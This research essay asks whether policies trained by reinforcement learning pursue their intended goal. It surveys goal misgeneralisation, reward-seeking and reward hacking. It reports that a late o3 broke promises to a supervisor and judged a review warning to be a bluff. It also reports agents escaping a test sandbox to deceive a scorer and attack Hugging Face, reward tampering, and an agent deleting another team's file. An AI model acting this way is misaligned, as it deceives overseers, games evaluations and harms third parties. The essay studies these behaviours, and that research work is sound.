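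This brings back trained policies and Shimi's question of how much training counts. Too little training may not bring out everything the model can do, which leaves the ceiling too low. Too much may teach new skills, and the original model would then lose points for lacking them. In the tower task, a researcher could partly separate these effects by comparing the original's errors with the trained copy's after the same number of measurements. If the copy is more accurate only because it measures more often, training has changed its effort, but if it is more accurate with the same readings, it has learned to use them better.

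Training serves a different purpose here than in Shimi's definition. It starts from the system under test and is used to find out what that system can do. A mediocre trained copy does not change what counts as full pursuit, because any better result achieved with the same abilities replaces it as the estimate.

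## Does training on a goal produce pursuit of that goal?

Shimi holds that a policy trained on a goal's reward, by definition, aims at that goal as fully as possible. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of the agents that reinforcement learning produces. On Turner's account, reward changes an agent, and what the changed agent pursues is a question of fact that someone has to answer by examining the agent.

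### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly. In the simplest one, the estimated gradient after a single run is

$$\hat\nabla J(\theta)=G\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $G$ is the total reward of the run. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one of the run's moves more probable, and $G$ only sets how far to go. Take a mouse that turns right from its starting square half the time, with a single parameter for that choice, the log-odds of turning right. With a step size of 1, a run along the short route (total reward 0.81) raises the probability of turning right to 60%. A run over the top (0.66) would instead raise the probability of going up to 58%. The reward enters the update as a multiplier, and the network never receives it as an input.

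The update strengthens whatever inside the network contributed to the rewarded moves. Suppose a mouse learns in a corridor where the cheese is always on the right, beside a dark wall. Its log-odds of going right are

$$w_c x_c+w_w x_w$$

where $x_c$ is the smell of cheese (positive from the right, negative from the left), $x_w$ is the sight of the wall, and both weights start at zero. Every rewarded step raises each weight in proportion to its input. If the inputs are equally strong, the weights stay equal, and when someone moves the cheese to the left they cancel out, so the mouse turns at random. If the sight of the wall is twice as strong as the smell, its weight also grows twice as fast. The wall then counts four times as much as the smell, and the mouse usually walks away from the cheese. The reward function was correct throughout.

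Turner gives the example of an AI that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button whenever it does. Even if the AI later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because the presses have strengthened computations that recognise and grab trash, and none that aim at button presses. The AI may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the AI into a system that no longer puts away trash.

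Turner argues that selecting for policies that earn a lot of reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking red objects earns as much reward as seeking the goal or seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but did not produce people who care mainly about that. The theorems that guarantee some algorithms converge on an optimal policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

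This is less of a problem for Shimi's benchmark than it might seem. He needs trained policies that pursue the cheese, so a mouse that loves cheese and cares nothing for reward would suit him. The difficulty is that the same mechanism can just as easily produce a mouse that loves the wall. If Turner is wrong about some agents and they do pursue reward, they are no use to Shimi either, because they would abandon the cheese as soon as reward was available elsewhere.

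### Agents that do track reward

Turner's critics reply that a training algorithm with no model can produce a network that has one. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the levers occasionally swap. A network with no inputs learns to pull the lever that paid in training and keeps pulling it after a swap. A recurrent network has a memory and can take its past choices and rewards as inputs. The same policy-gradient method can teach it to change levers after a run of failures, even once its parameters are fixed. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000, each failure multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so five failures in a row bring them to about even. A network that has learned this calculation follows the reward when the levers swap.

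AlphaZero is harder to classify. Its tree search picks moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and winning earns reward, so some critics count it as optimising reward. Turner does not expect a tree search guided by a network to optimise reward, and thinks the answer probably depends on how much of the computation is search done at the time of acting. He accepts that AIXI, the idealised optimiser, maximises reward by construction, but doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

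In Turner's behavioural test, a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. AlphaZero has never faced this choice, because the rules of Go make winning and reward the same thing.

Turner has revised one part of the argument. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think "this will lead to reward" any more than "this will make the wall blue". If the agent never has thoughts about reward, training can't reinforce them. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text is about rewards and graders. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood this, that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward, and that the question is empirical.

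### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic evidence comes from small networks playing video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

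Goal misgeneralisation is competent pursuit, in new situations, of something that only coincided with the goal in training. In the game *CoinRun*, some agents that misgeneralise still collect many coins, because the coin is often in their path. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes.

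The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no significant difference to them. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, while the part of the network that chooses moves had learned to go right.

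By Shimi's definition, this agent has full focus on the coin, because it was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues briefly considered a similar standard. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, which requires a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. They note that they could get this model by training an agent on that goal and recording the result, but they call this intractable. If the training had used the original levels, this method would also have made running past the coin look like typical coin-seeking.

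They tested the comparison on a grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate different failures. A path to the goal's old location had a surprise of 14.1 when treated as an agent's behaviour and 30 when treated as a device's. The method can therefore detect that such a system is pursuing something, and can identify its target as the old location because every accessible square is a candidate goal.

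More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. A maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

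Variety can't help when the goal itself is ambiguous. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward function doesn't determine whether that choice was right or wrong, so we can't use "whatever training on the goal produces" to judge whether the agent was fully pursuing its goal. Someone has to specify whether the goal was to reach yellow things or to reach lines.

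### Plans inside a trained network

Research on Sokoban shows that training without a model of the environment can yield much more than the simple habits, such as going right, that CoinRun might suggest. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless move may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well really plans or only follows complicated learned heuristics. They required that a planner form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them in what it does.

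Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle. They became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving.

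To test whether the plans affect the network's behavior, they built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. They then added the probes' directions to its activations to make it represent the long plan. Depending on the layer, the network took the long path in 90% to 99% of the path levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the box levels. With random directions of the same size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the path levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

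Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. Many of these channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high number on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time, and negative numbers at obstacles spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%.

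They also used this knowledge to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. When they strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level.

This is good evidence for Shimi's side. The network's plans end at the target squares, which vary from level to level, and Bush and colleagues found that it also plans sensibly in levels with extra boxes and targets. But the ability to plan does not determine what a network plans for. A Sokoban network trained only on levels with targets along the right-hand wall might plan routes to the wall instead of to the targets. In both experiments the reward was always at the target squares, so the results can't show whether the network would follow reward somewhere else.

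### Different motives, same behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training does not settle which motives an AI ends up with. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Training gives a pattern more influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. To predict which patterns will last, they draw a causal diagram in which the AI's actions lead to outcomes such as passing software tests, these outcomes lead to reward, and reward leads to influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment. A motive is favoured if acting on it also causes the things that lead to its selection.

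Several very different motives can do as well as possible in this model:

- A reward-seeker aims at reward itself, and reward leads directly to selection.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only after selection, such as power in the long run, so it earns reward as a means to that end.
- A bundle of narrower drives and habits can also earn full reward if, between them, they cover every situation in training.

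Imagine three mice of this kind, all much cleverer than real ones. The first goes to the cheese because reward is there. The second goes because it expects the trainer to release mice that perform well. The third follows the bottom wall to a corner and then turns left. All three reach the cheese in three moves, as does a fourth mouse that simply wants cheese. Training gives none of the four an advantage as long as the reward function is accurate. If it is flawed, the mouse that wants cheese does worse than the others.

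Since behaviour doesn't distinguish these motives, other factors matter more. Mallen and Shlegeris list several that favour different motives. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many specific ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Specific habits are faster because they require no reasoning about reward. There are far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than ways to seek reward. Current language models remain close to what they learned from text, partly because they never discover many of the tricks that would earn more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's model also has trouble with training in which early accidents determine what the AI explores later.

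A test in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful would catch some reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such experiments "honest tests" and argues that they would probably reveal a pure reward-seeker at first. They would work less well on an AI that mainly wants to remain in use, because it has a reason to refuse.

### How variety could favour reward-seeking

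A toy model from March 2026 asks when reward-seeking should win. It sorts training runs into those where the AI reasons about reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. If a share $p$ of runs are reward-seeking, and the two approaches earn $r$ and $l$ on average, the expected reward is

$$J=p\,r+(1-p)\,l$$

When the parameters are log-odds and all learn equally easily, gradient ascent strengthens the tendency to seek reward at a rate of $p(1-p)(r-l)$ and the task-specific skill at $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$. Suppose that 1% of runs are reward-seeking at first ($p = 0.01$), and that they earn 0.5 on average ($r$) while the others earn 0.2 ($l$). The first rate is then about 0.003 and the second about 0.16. On a single task, the specific skill therefore improves about fifty times faster and can catch up before reward-seeking spreads.

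If there are fifty such tasks, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them while specific skills do not, each task strengthens the same habit and the two rates become roughly equal. In simulations, reward-seeking took over once training included enough different tasks, and it took more tasks when the AI was initially less likely to reason about reward. This result held when the tasks differed in difficulty and similarity.

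The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps at the start and transfers well, and nobody has checked the model against real training. But it suggests a possible problem for Shimi, which is that although varying the coin's position stops an agent from pursuing the wall, varying the whole task may teach it to pursue a grader, because that is the one thing every task has in common.

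### Changing what a model believes about its grader

By 2026 researchers had some direct evidence on this question from large models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests in which a model is told what kind of number to output but also given a hint that a different number would earn reward. The models were versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities. A late version followed the hint more often than an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that people would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, and in some of those cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

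Tests like this have an obvious weakness. A capable model may recognise the hint as a test and respond with whatever it thinks the testers want. To get around this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believe about their graders without mentioning graders in the test:

1. They generated articles, memos and transcripts about a fictional world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.
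2. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 of these documents, and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities want, never what models do, because a model could imitate the behaviour without caring about the grader. Suppose a model uses a feature at a rate $p$ when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and at a rate $q$ when it believes the reverse. The measure is the gap between the two rates in log-odds:

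$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents describe a second authority because a simpler version failed. When they described only one, models inferred what the other authorities wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

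To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks it mostly did so, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

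They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same training run, all without safety training, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

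Choosing comprehensions over loops is harmless, and a model might reasonably take the grader as the best guide to what an exercise requires. In a second experiment, which is harder to explain that way, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completed tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

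| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promises, but learning that the leadership wanted honesty had hardly any effect when the grader wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

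The method also worked on models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research had taught two models to cheat on programming tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the tests. In the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

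These results contradict the strong version of Turner's claim, at least for pretrained language models. The late o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about reward changed but the task did not, which we would not expect from a system that had merely acquired useful habits. Højmark and colleagues cite further evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

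However, the trend comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. Training on thousands of documents could change a model in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall the documents when they were relevant. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not have learned to treat the documents as true. The measure also does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal.

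### Inside and outside the training situations

None of this prevents trained policies from serving as a benchmark in the situations that training covered. A well-trained mouse goes to the cheese whether it wants cheese, reward or release, and a measure that compares moves doesn't depend on which of these it wants. This may be why trained references do so well at goal recognition, where the observed actor and the reference usually move through the same environment.

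Outside those situations, the benchmark provides very little information. Shimi's distance compares policies in every state, including those that never came up in training. In those states, his set contains coin-seekers, policies that run right, and reward-seekers that look for a grader. A system that resembles any of them gets a high score. Shimi's later definition, in which a goal picks out states in many environments, helps with the policies that run right, because training can then put the coin in many places. It can't help with the reward-seekers, because a trainer would have to reward an agent for choosing the coin to teach it to prefer the coin to reward, which would put the reward at the coin again.

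Only a test after training can show whether a model pursues the goal it was trained on or whatever the grader rewards. A decisive experiment would train many copies of one language model to reach the cheese in mazes described in text. For some copies the cheese would always be in the same corner, for others it could be anywhere, and some would also train on many unrelated tasks, each with its own grader. Researchers would then use contrastive documents to convince the copies that the grader now rewards standing at some other landmark, while the instructions still ask for the cheese. In each test maze, the cheese, the old corner and the landmark would be in three different places.

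If nearly all the copies with varied training went to the cheese, Shimi's claim would hold for that kind of training, and trained policies could serve as a benchmark in new mazes too. If the copies trained on many tasks went to the landmark, more training on more tasks would make the benchmark worse. Højmark and colleagues came close to this experiment, but they studied a training run OpenAI had carried out for other purposes, so they could not vary its tasks to find which ones made o3 follow the grader.

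## What reward hacking shows about trained policies

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play it. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal.

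The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, returning each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The agent got a high score but didn't finish the race. This is not yet an objection to Shimi's benchmark. If the goal is to finish, his benchmark includes only policies trained with a reward for crossing the line, and OpenAI rewarded its agent for the score instead. The case counts against trained policies only if the agent could not have learned from a reward for finishing. That is possible, since a boat that steers at random may never finish a race and so never earn the reward.

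### Loopholes and tampering

In late 2025 Turner pointed out that people use "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. The first is exploiting a loophole to earn reward in a way the designers did not intend, as the boat did and as a programming model does when it hardcodes the answers to the tests. The second is aiming at the reward signal itself, most obviously by tampering with it. The mouse that pushes against the wall is exploiting a loophole, but it would be tampering if it broke into the trainer's computer and set its reward to a million.

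Trainers can close a loophole by correcting the reward function. Tampering would defeat even a perfect reward function, because the number that reaches the learner would no longer depend on the cheese. AIXI would have reason to tamper, because it receives its reward as an input and maximises it. A planner whose goal is a state in its model would not, since changing the number does not bring the mouse closer to the cheese. Widespread tampering would therefore be a reason to prefer such planners to trained policies as the benchmark.

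So far, tampering seems to be rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead them gradually towards modifying their own reward function. By Turner's count, they did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Even a rate several times higher would be low for an experiment designed to encourage tampering. But a model can pursue reward and still not tamper, perhaps because it doesn't consider tampering or predicts that it would be caught. The late version of o3 followed its grader's preferences without tampering with the reward signal.

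*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later and more worrying incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Turner counts deceiving whatever assigns the reward as an attempt to influence the reward signal. However, these agents were trying to get a high test score, and they may have wanted it for some reason other than reward. We also cannot tell from one incident how common such behaviour is.

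### The boat race as a text game

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied reward hacking under more controlled conditions. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Each environment has an observed reward, which the agent earns, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward reflects progress around the track. An agent can also earn observed reward without making progress, by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off it.

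Four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the observed reward. The training method compares four runs from the same starting point and makes the moves in the more successful runs more likely. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, they stepped back and forth on a single arrow. The table shows some of these results and those of larger models not trained on the task.

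| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned slightly more observed reward than the models that had learned the trick of stepping back and forth. If the runs were equally long, the trick earns no more reward than completing laps, so a planner with the same reward would have no reason to prefer it. The flawed reward made the trick possible, but it doesn't explain why training produced it.

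Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models process the grid well enough to find the nearest reward immediately, and training then strengthens that behaviour. They never complete a lap, so training cannot strengthen lap completion. A bonus for randomness and finer credit for individual moves did not fix this. In Absent Supervisor, another environment, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome.

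Training can fail in this way even when the reward is accurate. In Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are identical, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. It loses 1 point per step, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models rarely found the goal, and they learned in training to head for the water because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. A planner would walk to the goal. One training run of the 14B model learned to do this, scoring about 45, but others did not.

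In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, the reward is clearly part of the problem. It penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. The trained 14B model earned about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a planner would also take it.

The results for models not trained on the task are weaker evidence of hacking. When GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells in Boat Race, Çağatan and Zhao called it reward hacking. But its hidden reward was higher than its observed reward, and its instructions did not mention a goal or a reward function. A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 because it mistook the off-switch for something to collect.

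### How often current models cheat

More realistic tests show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

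OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), but this doesn't explain the nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates.

Reinforcement learning is a standard part of training such models, so it evidently doesn't produce a fixed rate of cheating. The tracker can't show whether better rewards, other training or something else caused the difference. Its overall rate also counts loopholes and tampering together, so it doesn't show how many agents were pursuing the score itself.

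### Would a planner do any better?

A planner that tried to maximise the CoastRunners score would also circle the lagoon, unless it found something that scored more. In the maze with the badly chosen reward, it would go straight to the corner and push against the wall. A learner might not discover the trick. AIXI would exploit the reward too, once it had learned how the maze works.

Mathematically, a pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other. A theorem in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair can avoid being hackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank the policies in the same order (as summarised by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws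 for Reward Optimization*). The definition doesn't refer to any learning algorithm, so whether a reward is hackable depends on how it relates to the goal, not on how an agent finds its policy.

Reward hacking is mainly evidence that the reward misstates the goal. It counts against trained policies in particular when a planner could use the goal directly but a learner could not. This can happen because the learner would reach the goal too rarely to learn from it, as with the boat, or because the trainer can't check the goal. In the Tomato Watering environment, an agent can use a bucket to make all the tomatoes look watered. A planner with a correct model of the garden can aim to water the tomatoes, but a trainer who sees only a camera image can't reward watering them over making them look watered. Planners don't always have this advantage. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a good summary,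 so a planner would also need a substitute for that goal.

Another disadvantage of trained policies is that they may keep bad habits after someone corrects the reward, whereas a planner's next plan will follow the corrected goal. Faisal reports that in research published by Anthropic in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This problem doesn't arise if we train a new policy from scratch for each goal. But for language tasks, the reference would normally start from an existing model, which may already have learned to cheat.

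### Extra rewards that keep the goal intact

Adding extra rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it has a long history of mistakes. In the 1990s, researchers who taught a simulated cyclist by rewarding progress towards its destination found that it rode in a loop and collected the reward indefinitely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent such failures. Their method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

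$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the maze, suppose the two cells next to the cheese have a potential of 0.5 and all others have 0. With the discount of 0.9, moving into the bottom right corner earns $0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$. Pushing against the wall then earns $0.45-0.5=-0.05$ each time, or a discounted total of −0.5 if the mouse does it forever. Stepping onto the cheese earns $1+0-0.5=0.5$. The mouse is still guided toward the cheese, but it no longer has a reason to stay in the corner.

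This works because nearly all the extra rewards cancel out when we add them up over a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends at the cheese, the first term on the right is zero because the cheese has zero potential. If the run goes on forever, the discount shrinks that term to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the mouse starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this if nothing more is known about the environment.

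DeepMind (2020) uses the boat race to illustrate how a shaping reward can change the optimal policy, and describes the points for targets as such a reward. If the potential were progress along the course, a circling boat would lose on the way back the reward it gained on the way out. But shaping only adds to a reward for the real goal, and CoastRunners had no such reward, so OpenAI would have had to add one for finishing the race.

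The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies. A learner that stops improving before reaching the optimum may behave differently depending on the potential. For example, the Boat Race models might learn to complete laps with a good potential but stay stuck with a poor one. Two researchers who chose different potentials could therefore get different trained benchmarks for the same goal, even though an exact planner would find the same optimal policies with either potential.

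### When more training makes things worse

For goals such as writing a good answer, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on preference labels from the gold model, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

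They used reinforcement learning and a simple form of search called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

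Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At $d=4$ the whole gain has disappeared, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-$n$ using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

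Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better within the proxy's training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even when they have become far too long.

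*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, and its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the amount of preference data limits the improvement. In their simplified model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the greatest possible gain is

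$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence from the original policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%. Beyond that limit, allowing the policy to change more doesn't raise the achievable gain. In experiments over the same range of data, the best gold score achieved rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

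These results show that more optimisation can take a policy further from the goal, but they don't show that training in particular is the cause. The decline also occurs with best-of-$n$, which doesn't train the policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak than best-of-$n$.

Reward hacking creates a new problem for Shimi's benchmark when the reward is only a proxy. Shimi looked for a minimum amount of training, but we would also need a maximum. His later requirement of a minimum reward wouldn't help, because an overtrained policy would easily reach that minimum on the proxy.

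### How to find the cause

Researchers could use the text gridworlds to separate the effects of a bad reward from those of bad learning. They could train copies of the same models on the observed reward, the hidden reward, and the hidden reward with potential-based shaping. They could also calculate the optimal policy for each reward with an exact planner, which is practical on grids this small. If the optimal policy for the observed reward exploits it, and models trained on the hidden reward behave as intended, then the observed reward caused the hacking. If models trained on the hidden reward behave as intended only with shaping, the trained benchmark depends on the trainer's choice of potential.

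For larger models, researchers first need a reliable way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) instead plants loopholes in programming and command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

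Developers could train one copy of a model on tasks with planted loopholes and another on the same tasks without them, then give both copies new tasks with different loopholes. If only the copy trained with loopholes cheated, accurate training rewards might be enough for trained policies to serve as a benchmark. If both cheated equally often, correcting the rewards in those tasks would not be enough, and developers would next check whether the model already cheated before this training.

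## How far trained policies fall short of the best possible

The mouse's table of move values comes with a guarantee. The update that fills the table is called Q-learning, and a theorem from the early 1990s proves that in a finite environment its entries converge to the true value of every move, which makes the resulting policy optimal. The theorem has two conditions. The learner must keep trying every action in every state without end, and the step sizes $\alpha_n$ for each entry must satisfy

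$$\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_n\alpha_n^2<\infty$$

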